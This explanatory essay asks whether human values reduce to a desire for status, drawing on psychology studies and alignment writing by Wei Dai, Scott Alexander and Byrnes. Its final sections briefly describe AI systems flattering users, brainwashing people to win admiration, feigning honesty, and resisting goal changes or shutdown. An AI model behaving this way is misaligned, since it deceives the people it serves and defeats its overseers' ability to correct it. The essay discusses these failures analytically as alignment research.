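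The advantage can also last into adulthood. Söğüt and colleagues cite a study in which nearly 60 per cent of the junior and senior players in the early rounds of Grand Slam tournaments were born in the first half of the year. Early success may have made them love tennis, but coaches also tend to mistake older children for more talented ones and give them better training. A child whom no coach selects may quit for lack of practice partners, even if she never cared about admiration.

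Gymnastics might help separate these explanations, because smaller and later-maturing children sometimes have the advantage there. A child who wants to stand out should be drawn from tennis to gymnastics if she was born in December, and from gymnastics to tennis if she was born in January. To distinguish this from selection by coaches, researchers could study clubs that accept everyone and give all members the same training.

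### When a friend does better

In the 1980s the psychologist Abraham Tesser developed a theory, called self-evaluation maintenance, about how people react when others outdo them. According to Tesser, a friend's success threatens a person's opinion of herself if it involves a skill she considers important to who she is. She can respond by trying to do better, distancing herself from the friend, or deciding that the skill matters less to her. If the skill never mattered to her, she can enjoy the friend's success.

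Tesser and his colleagues tested whether people come to value what they are good at by telling participants that another person had done better or worse than they had on an unfamiliar task. Participants considered the skill less important when the person who outdid them seemed close or similar to them. In a related experiment, students gave clues to friends and strangers in a word game. When the game supposedly measured something important, they gave their friends harder clues than they gave strangers.

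The first result comes closest to showing directly that people stop caring about what they are worse at. But it is easy to stop caring about a skill one heard of ten minutes ago, and a violinist who has practised for twenty years may not be able to stop caring about the violin after hearing a better player. Participants may also have said the skill was unimportant just to console themselves. The samples were small by current standards, so these experiments deserve less weight than the school studies.

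The role of closeness is also a little odd if people are protecting their public standing. Losing to a stranger in front of colleagues lowers a person's standing with them at least as much as losing to a friend does. Tesser's theory is about a person's opinion of herself, which may or may not depend on her reputation.

Jennifer Crocker and Connie Wolfe (2001) argued in *Contingencies of Self-Worth* that people stake their self-worth on different things, so the same failure can devastate one person and hardly bother another. They drew on the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1890 that he was mortified if others knew more psychology than he did but was content to know no Greek. Crocker and her colleagues later followed students applying to graduate school and found that acceptances and rejections affected self-esteem more among those who had staked their self-worth on academic ability.

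The prediction that people come to care about what they are good at would be supported if they stake their self-worth where they expect to succeed. James is an example, although he may have become a psychologist because he found the mind more interesting than Greek. The questionnaire that Crocker's group later developed covers seven domains: appearance, academic ability, competition, other people's approval, family support, virtue and God's love. Approval and competition are the closest to status. People who stake their self-worth on virtue or God's love do not obviously need other people's admiration, although a congregation may well admire them for it.

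### What people admire in different countries

Someone who seeks status wherever she can get it has more reason to change her pursuits if different societies admire different things. In *Human Status Criteria*, Buss, Durkee and colleagues (2020) asked 2,751 people in 14 countries how items from a list of 240 actions, qualities and events would affect a person's status and reputation, on a scale from −4 to +4. Being a trusted group member ranked highest, with an average of 3.05, followed by intelligence (2.96) and getting into a prestigious university (2.95). Kindness scored 2.59, and a reputation as a thief ranked lowest, at −3.30.

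The countries seem to largely agree. Buss and colleagues later asked two more groups of Americans to rate the items, one for status alone and the other for reputation alone. Their ratings correlated with those from the original countries at 0.85 on average and 0.73 at the lowest. But the list mixes honesty and courage with theft and dirtiness, so the correlations would be high even if countries disagreed about whether a surgeon deserves more respect than a footballer. Most participants were also young and easy to recruit.

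Buss and colleagues point out that how much people agree about what to admire depends on how generally one describes the achievement. Canadians may admire hockey and Europeans football, but both admire athletic ability. This qualifies the 2018 essayist's claim that only accident determines which contests carry prestige, because the preference for hockey or football may be accidental even if admiration for athletes is not.

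If the broad criteria for status are similar everywhere, moving abroad will rarely be a clear test of the single-drive account. Someone who is trustworthy, intelligent and amusing can expect respect in most places, and so has little reason to change their values.

The list also bears on whether a drive for status would make human values simple. Buss and colleagues think that people evolved many specific mechanisms for judging others, much as they evolved separate tastes for sugar, fat, salt and protein. If they are right, people who admire courage and kindness care about those traits, at least in others. A person's desire for status might then be simple only because the people whose admiration she wants have complex values.

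### Other reasons to follow one's talents

A person with many values would also move towards what she is good at. Suppose she gets as much satisfaction from learning a piece of music as from finishing a picture. If she can learn three pieces or finish one picture in a month, she should choose music, even on a desert island, where she has no status to gain. Talent makes an activity more productive, and rank helps people discover their talents. A child of nine does not know how hard other children find long division, so coming top of the class helps him learn that he is good at it.

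Researchers could tell every pupil exactly how she compares with the whole country, so that her class rank would add little to what she knew about her ability. If her rank still affected which subjects she pursued, learning about ability would be a poor explanation, and classmates' respect would become a more plausible one.

Researchers should measure how much pupils enjoy a subject as well as how much time they spend on it. A pupil who is good at maths may work hard at it to get into a good university and still dislike it. To see whether her tastes had changed, researchers could give her a free afternoon with maths puzzles, novels and paints, and promise that nobody would mark or see what she did. If chance success at nine made her choose the puzzles at 14, she would seem to have come to value maths for itself. Her interest might have begun because others admired her, but it would no longer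 depend on their admiration.

Another test is to vary who knows the rank. The English pupils received only a broad grade in the tests at 11, and 85 per cent got one of the top two grades, so the results did not reveal their exact ranks. But many primary schools seat children by ability, and most of the class probably knew who sat at the top table. Researchers could tell some pupils their rank in private and announce other pupils' ranks to the class. If only announced ranks changed what pupils pursued, status would be the likely cause. An equal effect from private ranks would point to learning or self-esteem, although pupils might still hope to impress people later.

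The single-drive account's boldest predictions concern love for people and commitment to causes. If a man loves his children only for the status that fatherhood brings, his love should fade when he moves to a street full of better fathers. If a woman campaigns against malaria only for status, she should lose interest when more gifted campaigners join her, whereas someone who wants fewer people to die of malaria should be delighted. She might hand over the speeches and do the accounts instead, but that would be a sensible use of her talents whichever motive she had. To tell the motives apart, we need a case in which stepping back would help the cause but lose her the credit.

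None of the rank studies described here tests this. Dadgar's list includes a study of class rank and family life, but rank could affect when people marry or have children by changing their education and income, without changing how much they love anyone.

### People who persist without esteem

Most people who play a sport are not outstanding at it. Only about 12 per cent of the licensed players in the Turkish study had a national ranking, and the rest may have kept playing because they liked tennis. But unranked players can still gain esteem. A girl may be the best player in her street, and her grandparents may admire her for playing at all.

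People who hide their work are harder to explain by a drive for status. Henry Darger, a hospital janitor in Chicago, spent decades on an illustrated story of more than 15,000 pages, which his landlord discovered shortly before Darger died in 1973. Vivian Maier, a nanny, took over 100,000 photographs and showed them to very few people. Both are famous now, and perhaps each imagined an audience, though Maier left many rolls of film undeveloped, which would be a strange way to seek admiration, even from posterity.

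Two unusual people don't show what most people want, but they do count against the claim that nobody keeps up a demanding pursuit without esteem. There may be many more like them, since the public normally hears of such people only if somebody finds and admires their work. A man who painted mediocre watercolours for forty years without recognition would be equally good evidence, even if his family threw the paintings away and nobody wrote about him.

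Persistence also has explanations that involve neither status nor love of the activity. A failed novelist may carry on out of habit, because she has already given up so much for her writing, or because she still expects to succeed. Status may still play a part if she belongs to a small circle of writers who respect her. It is the weakest explanation when she could easily get more esteem elsewhere. Suppose she is a celebrated cook whose friends beg her to open a restaurant and find her novels embarrassing. If she knows this and still spends every free morning on the novels for twenty years, she is turning down admiration in order to write.

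## Whether desires rooted in status count as values

The novelist who turns down admiration in order to write may have started writing to be admired. Similarly, a mathematician may have solved puzzles at school to impress a teacher and now think about prime numbers on holiday, when nobody is watching. On the single-drive account, he still values status and mathematics is only the form his desire took, whereas on the many-values account, he used to value status and now values mathematics.

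The cause of a desire does not usually settle what the desire is for. A woman who joined a choir to meet men, and is still singing thirty years into her marriage, presumably likes singing. A mathematician who took up the subject to win respect is harder to judge if that motive still drives him without his knowing it, so that his love of mathematics would fade once it stopped bringing him respect.

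### A mind in two parts

In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai describes a toy model of such a mind. He offers it as a test for people who hope to work out someone's preferences and give them to a machine in a consistent form. An unconscious part, the "master", wants only health, sex, status and power. A conscious part, the "slave", decides what the person does and says. It wants pleasure, freedom from pain and whatever else the master has made it want. The master cannot act directly, but it can reward or hurt the slave and rewrite its goals.

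For example, the unconscious part might make a man obsessed with number theory so that he wins status as a mathematician. Years later, when circumstances change, it gives him new goals. He suddenly decides that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and goes into politics and philanthropy without suspecting why.

Wei Dai thinks the model explains why the mathematician is honest when he says he loves mathematics for its own sake, because the part of him that talks has no access to the other part. It would also explain why idealists sincerely seek power to help people, and often lose interest in helping once their power is secure. And it offers a reason why one person loves astronomy and another loves model trains. Wei Dai says *Thou Art Godshatter* leaves this unexplained, since it deals only with why human values are not simple.

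If the model is right, Yudkowsky's test of offering a better route to the supposed goal can mislead. Suppose somebody offers the mathematician greater admiration for selling insurance, and he refuses because the conscious part of his mind wants mathematics. His refusal wouldn't show that he was never after status, because the unconscious part may not have rewritten his goals yet. A fair test would have to wait a few years after the offer to see whether his goals changed.

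One commenter found mathematics an implausible choice for someone seeking status, since too few people become admired for it to justify all the talent that goes into it. Another mentioned Isaac Newton, who won great status but had no children. The first commenter suggested that the brain has a general mechanism that turns social encouragement into obsession. Every society needs people to persist at odd tasks, such as hunting whales, and a love of mathematics could be this mechanism misfiring.

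On the commenter's theory, encouragement starts the obsession, which can then continue even if it no longer brings status. The evidence from English schools fits this theory somewhat better than it fits Wei Dai's model, because the effect of a high rank in primary school outlasted the admiration it brought.

### Whose preferences a machine should serve

Wei Dai asks what a machine should do if it is to give this man what he wants, and he considers three answers.

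The machine could treat the man as a single agent whose real values are health, sex, status and power, with mathematics only a means to them. Every mind contains routines with narrow aims, such as keeping the person upright, and nobody counts those aims among the person's values. But the conscious part of the man may be the only part that experiences anything, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The conscious part is also in charge from day to day, and it could rebel against the unconscious part. For example, during an altruistic phase, the man could build an altruistic AI and switch it on before the unconscious part removes his altruism.

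The machine could instead serve the conscious part alone, but that part's preferences keep changing. The machine would promote number theory if it examined the man at 30 and philanthropy if it examined him at 50. This element of chance seems wrong to Wei Dai. A commenter replied that people often come to want things by accident and then want them for their own sake, most obviously when they fall in love. That is a good answer to the worry about accidental origins, but it leaves open whether the machine should protect the 30-year-old's love of mathematics from the coming change.

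Two other commenters disagreed about a similar case. One imagined a boy who values sweets and video games and thinks girls are disgusting, and said he would stay like that forever if a machine served only his conscious wishes. The other was glad to have grown out of such tastes, but thought the change had been a disaster for his younger self, close to death.

Wei Dai's third candidate is a compromise between the conscious and unconscious parts. He associates this approach with Robin Hanson, but was not sure of the reasons for it. Hanson answered that the conscious part could adopt goals closer to the unconscious ones, so that the unconscious goals would need less rewriting. The drawback is that people more readily befriend someone who sincerely professes noble aims, and a person with less internal conflict would have to be more honest about their less noble ones.

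Yudkowsky took the master in Wei Dai's model to be natural selection, which has left people with a jumble of influences and no plan behind them, so he saw nobody to compromise with. Wei Dai replied that he had meant the unconscious parts of a living brain. Another critic objected that neither the conscious nor the unconscious part is really an agent, and that the model replaces one person whose wants are unclear with two smaller ones.

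This criticism most weakens the claim that status is what the mathematician really values. That claim requires something in him to pursue status steadily while his other goals change. If his unconscious mind is a collection of reactions to praise, snubs and attention, then his love of mathematics may be his steadiest desire. And even if Wei Dai's model were exactly right, the unconscious part would pursue health, sex and power as well as status. The narrower status claim exempts health and sex as basic needs, but it doesn't exempt power, which is not a form of status.

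### The conscious mind as a press office

Wei Dai's model left out akrasia, the failure to do what one sincerely believes one should. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, extended the model to include it in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010). He compares the conscious mind to a public relations agency. In his account, people have drives for sex, status and survival that they would rather not announce, and most people are bad liars. Because the conscious mind believes in the noble aims it professes, it can defend them without lying.

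A person whose actions never matched these professions would soon run out of allies, and the spokesman would also become suspicious. The unconscious part therefore allows some good behaviour. How much depends on how valuable a good reputation is, how much the deed would improve it, and how much the person must give up to do it. A man in love with a woman who cares about rainforests may give a few dollars to save them, but probably won't if the smallest acceptable gift is $1,000.

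Alexander once crossed the road to avoid a beggar. This was odd, because he could have given the man money or refused. Crossing the road let him keep his money and his belief that he was compassionate. Some households that avoided a fundraiser after finding a flyer on the door may have done so for the same reason. But several commenters thought that people avoid beggars for simpler reasons, such as embarrassment or the smell.

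Another commenter objected to explaining so much by status. Babies will keep pressing a foot pedal that moves a toy above the cot until they have mastered it, with no obvious gain in status. In this commenter's experience, people often give up status for affection, safety or stimulation, so a theory with only one drive predicts their behaviour badly.

Alexander also disagrees with Wei Dai about which part of the mind controls a person's actions. He thinks the unconscious part acts and the conscious part then takes the credit. If so, a machine that learned values from what people do would learn their unconscious aims, while one that learned from what they say would learn the aims they consciously profess. In Wei Dai's version, both machines would conclude that the man wants mathematics.

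Byrnes rejected this sort of built-in self-deception in an online exchange in 2026. A reader had suggested that even people who care about truth probably choose their topics by subconsciously calculating status. Byrnes replied that genes could not produce such a specific blind spot, just as a programmer could not edit an image classifier's training code so that the trained system would be confused about the tyres of one model of car. He concluded that it is harder than people think to dismiss someone who says she isn't trying to impress anyone.

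This objection seems fair against the press office account, which requires the part of the mind that explains our behavior to be unaware of exactly the motives that would embarrass us. It is weaker against the idea that people overlook their motives, since they can do that without any mechanism for hiding them.

### When love of the subject comes first

The story of the mathematician assumes that he wanted respect first and came to love mathematics afterwards. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes how the order could be reversed, using the example of Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may have taken up wine because his friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about it, which Byrnes calls the "person-first" route. Or he may have followed the "desire-first" route, in which he first loved drinking wine, then came to admire other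 enthusiasts, and became proud of his own knowledge because he now cared about their good opinion.

Bob ends up talking about wine too much and enjoying being thought an expert by either route. His pride shows only that he wants respect now, though an observer who meets him at 50 could easily conclude that he had always been after status. To find out whether he would still want wine without the respect, one would have to change his circumstances, for instance by moving him to a town where nobody else drinks.

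### Whether values would shrink on reflection

Wei Dai returned to the subject in 2011, arguing that complicated behaviour is poor evidence of complicated values. This argument does not depend on dividing the mind. It assumes that a person's real values are those she would hold in reflective equilibrium, after thinking through all her intuitions and resolving the conflicts among them. Evolution may have given her a hundred motives, but she might keep only a few of them. Similarly, a person with Tourette's syndrome can swear at random without valuing it, and a gambling habit need not express anything the gambler cares about.

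He tried this on boredom. He knew that he got bored, but he could find no clear reason to want to. He then asked why a future where everybody enjoyed the same thing over and over seemed bad to him. The feeling seemed to come from a dislike of things that are too easy. That dislike seemed to come from a wish to signal that he liked a challenge, and he did not want to base his values on that wish.

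Wei Dai's reasoning is awkward for the single-drive account. When he suspected that one of his values came from a desire to make an impression, he became less inclined to keep it, rather than concluding that he really valued impressing people. If most people reasoned like this, reflection might leave them with simple values, but status would not be among them. The single-drive account could then describe well how people behave but not what they would choose to care about. Other people might react differently. The mathematician could learn that he took up the subject to impress his teacher and keep doing mathematics anyway.

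One of several people who disputed the argument held that simplicity is rare, so anyone who expects to find it needs strong evidence. Brains contain a great deal of information, and on this view, expecting all of it to amount to a short list of values is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Wei Dai answered that much of the information may be irrelevant to what a person values. Another participant added that simple things are common enough in mathematics, so one would have to show that minds are different. The comparison with air has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's counting argument, because reflection isn't random and people who reflect are often looking for general principles.

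A better reply is that many desires give people reasons to keep them. A mother who considers whether to stop caring about her children's safety will notice that they would be less safe if she did, and because she cares about their safety, that is a reason to keep caring. The same may be true of a desire for varied experiences. One objection is that beliefs can also support themselves in this way, which is no reason to keep them. That is true, but the problem with such a belief is that it may be false, and it is not obvious what the corresponding fault in a mother's love would be.

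A mathematician has less reason to keep his love of primes than his attachments to other people. If he wants a particular theorem proved, he has some reason to stay interested until somebody proves it. But if he simply enjoys the work, he could swap it for an equal enjoyment of chess and lose nothing he cares about. Reflection may therefore simplify people's hobbies more than their attachments.

The result also depends on where reflection starts. One participant said that he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, whereas Wei Dai would begin by weakening his, so they could end up far apart. Wei Dai agreed, and thought it fairly obvious that people with different intuitions, especially about how to settle conflicts between intuitions, would reach different conclusions. Someone who feels strongly that values ought to be simple may therefore end up with simple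 ones. If so, the answer to whether human values reduce to one thing differs from person to person.

People often want something without wanting to want it, such as sweets, or wish they liked something they don't, such as homework. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes argues that the desires people endorse on reflection are mostly those that would impress their friends and idols, if those people could read their minds. He attributes this to Approval Reward, the innate pleasure in other people's approval.

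If Byrnes is right, a wish for approval could determine which values people keep after reflection, without being one of those values itself. People think less of those who seem to crave status, so a person who wants to be admired has a reason to disown the craving, even in private. The theory would also explain why people with different friends reach different conclusions about what they value. But Byrnes says that the desires people endorse come mostly but not exclusively from approval, and a mother's wish to keep her children safe hardly seems to depend on what others think of her.

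### Whether everyone's wish for status can be met

If people want status, it matters whether they can all have it. Suppose two people care only about being the better tennis player. The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, so the total is 0 whoever wins.

With a second contest, the video game DOTA, one person can win at tennis and the other at DOTA. If each cares more about the contest she wins, giving it a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.2, each gains 1 and loses 0.2. That leaves each person 0.8 better off, for a total of +1.6.

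| | Tennis winner | Other player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contest | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Two contests, equal weights | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Two contests, weights 1 and 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | +1.6 |

*What two people gain from one contest or two. In the last two rows, each person wins one contest and loses the other.*

In the 2018 exchange, one participant suggested that people could find niches in which they rank high, such as being the best left-handed pitcher in a minor baseball league by runs allowed. The commenter who had defended the status claim objected that many small zero-sum games still add up to zero. That is correct if everyone gives every contest the same weight, as in the second row of the table. The reply was that people can give contests different weights. Someone who cares more about a contest than others do can gain more from winning it than the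 others lose. If each person gives a weight of w to the contest they lose, the total in the example is 2 × (1 − w), which is positive whenever w is below 1.

Some evidence suggests that people give different weights to different kinds of status. Respect from friends and colleagues predicts well-being better than socioeconomic status does, so people seem to care more about their standing in small groups than in society at large.

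However, the most extreme version of the answer does not work for status, because status depends on other people's admiration. If only one person in the world cares about left-handed pitching, she can be proud of her record, but nobody will admire her for it. If her audience consists of other pitchers who all want to be the best, she can rise in rank only when someone else falls, so gains and losses within the league again sum to zero. Status need not be zero-sum when the audience is not competing. A violinist's listeners lose nothing when they admire her, and she may admire one of them for his cooking.

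Small communities therefore help most when their members care about different things and are willing to admire pursuits they do not care to take up themselves. A defender of the single-drive account then has to explain why people give activities the weights they do. Status is still the only value involved if someone gives weight to tennis because her friends play it, but not if she does so because she likes tennis.

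### What a machine would have to be told

Even if status were people's only value, a machine that served it would need a definition of status. If the machine were instead told to make people feel approved of, it could do this by flattery, without raising anyone's standing.

The proper goal is hard to specify, which makes the shortcut tempting. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes says he does not know how to make a complicated aim, described in ordinary language, the single-minded goal of a machine modeled on the human brain. He has some ideas for simple or concrete targets, and for targets connected with people's feelings. But a machine whose goal was to please people with its answers in the short term would give convincing answers, which might not be correct.

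Wrongly assuming that people want only status could also do more harm than wrongly assuming that they have many values. If designers assume many values when people really want only status, their machine will help people play tennis, do mathematics and see their friends, which will still provide some respect, though indirectly. If designers wrongly assume that people want only status, the machine may give a mathematician fame for a theorem he didn't prove, and nothing in its goal would require it to let him work on the next one. This is a reason to assume many values while the evidence is uncertain.

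A machine may need detailed knowledge of what people care about even to serve a simple value. In the 2011 discussion, one participant imagined asking an AI for a cheeseburger. The AI would have to know not to kill the neighbour's dog for meat. Wei Dai replied that a simple rule might be enough, such as a penalty for letting anything of consequence except a cheeseburger cross a certain boundary. He also argued that a person's real values might be simpler than the instructions for doing one task while leaving the rest of the world alone.

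Byrnes thinks giving a machine its own desire for status would go badly. A superintelligent machine that wanted human admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. Even a weaker machine would learn the wrong lesson from approval, because its designers could approve of dishonest behavior that seemed good to them. Byrnes expects seeming honest to be easier to learn than being honest.

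He would therefore leave status-seeking out and hopes to use the desire-first route instead. A machine that disliked being confused might come to take pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully, as he believes he did. He admits that the scheme is convoluted and that he still doesn't fully understand how it would work.

### Why people let their goals change

Byrnes does think that approval-seeking gives people one trait that designers would like in machines. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, explains that most goals give an AI a reason to resist having them changed, because an AI usually achieves a goal better if it keeps pursuing it. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to its goals.

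People are often relaxed about changes in their desires. They expect to care about different things at 50 than at 20, and they generally see openness to change as a virtue. Byrnes traces this attitude to approval. An AI that wants to cure cancer should also want to keep that desire, because losing it would make a cure less likely. But if people judge their own desires mainly by whether their friends and idols would admire those desires, they don't have that reason to keep them, and they will be glad to change if their friends admire open-mindedness.

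Byrnes does not expect future machines to share this trait by default. Language models learn largely by imitating people, and they behave to some extent as if they cared about approval. Researchers disagree about whether this would last in more powerful systems, and Byrnes takes no side. Agents that learn mainly from rewards would lack the trait unless programmers wrote it into the reward, which nobody yet knows how to do.

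One critic of the proposal compared a superintelligence that wanted approval to a machine that maximises smiles, which would be no use to people who want to smile because they are happy. Another reply suggested that people may instead refrain from scheming because members of a society constantly correct one another, which thousands of copies of one AI, training their own successors, might not do. Byrnes wavered on whether the desire for approval restrains people only while they might be caught. He concluded that some kinds of pride can survive a great imbalance of power, though not automatically. For instance, a person may want to be worthy in the eyes of a cartoon character, who cannot be brainwashed.

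Wanting approval also does not explain all of people's attitudes to their own desires. If the mathematician judges his desires by what would impress his friends, he should be tempted by a pill that would replace his love of his subject with an equal love of something they admire more. A similar pill might replace a father's love for his children with a passion for public service, in a town that admires public servants more than fathers. Hardly any father would take it, however much he wanted his neighbours' respect.
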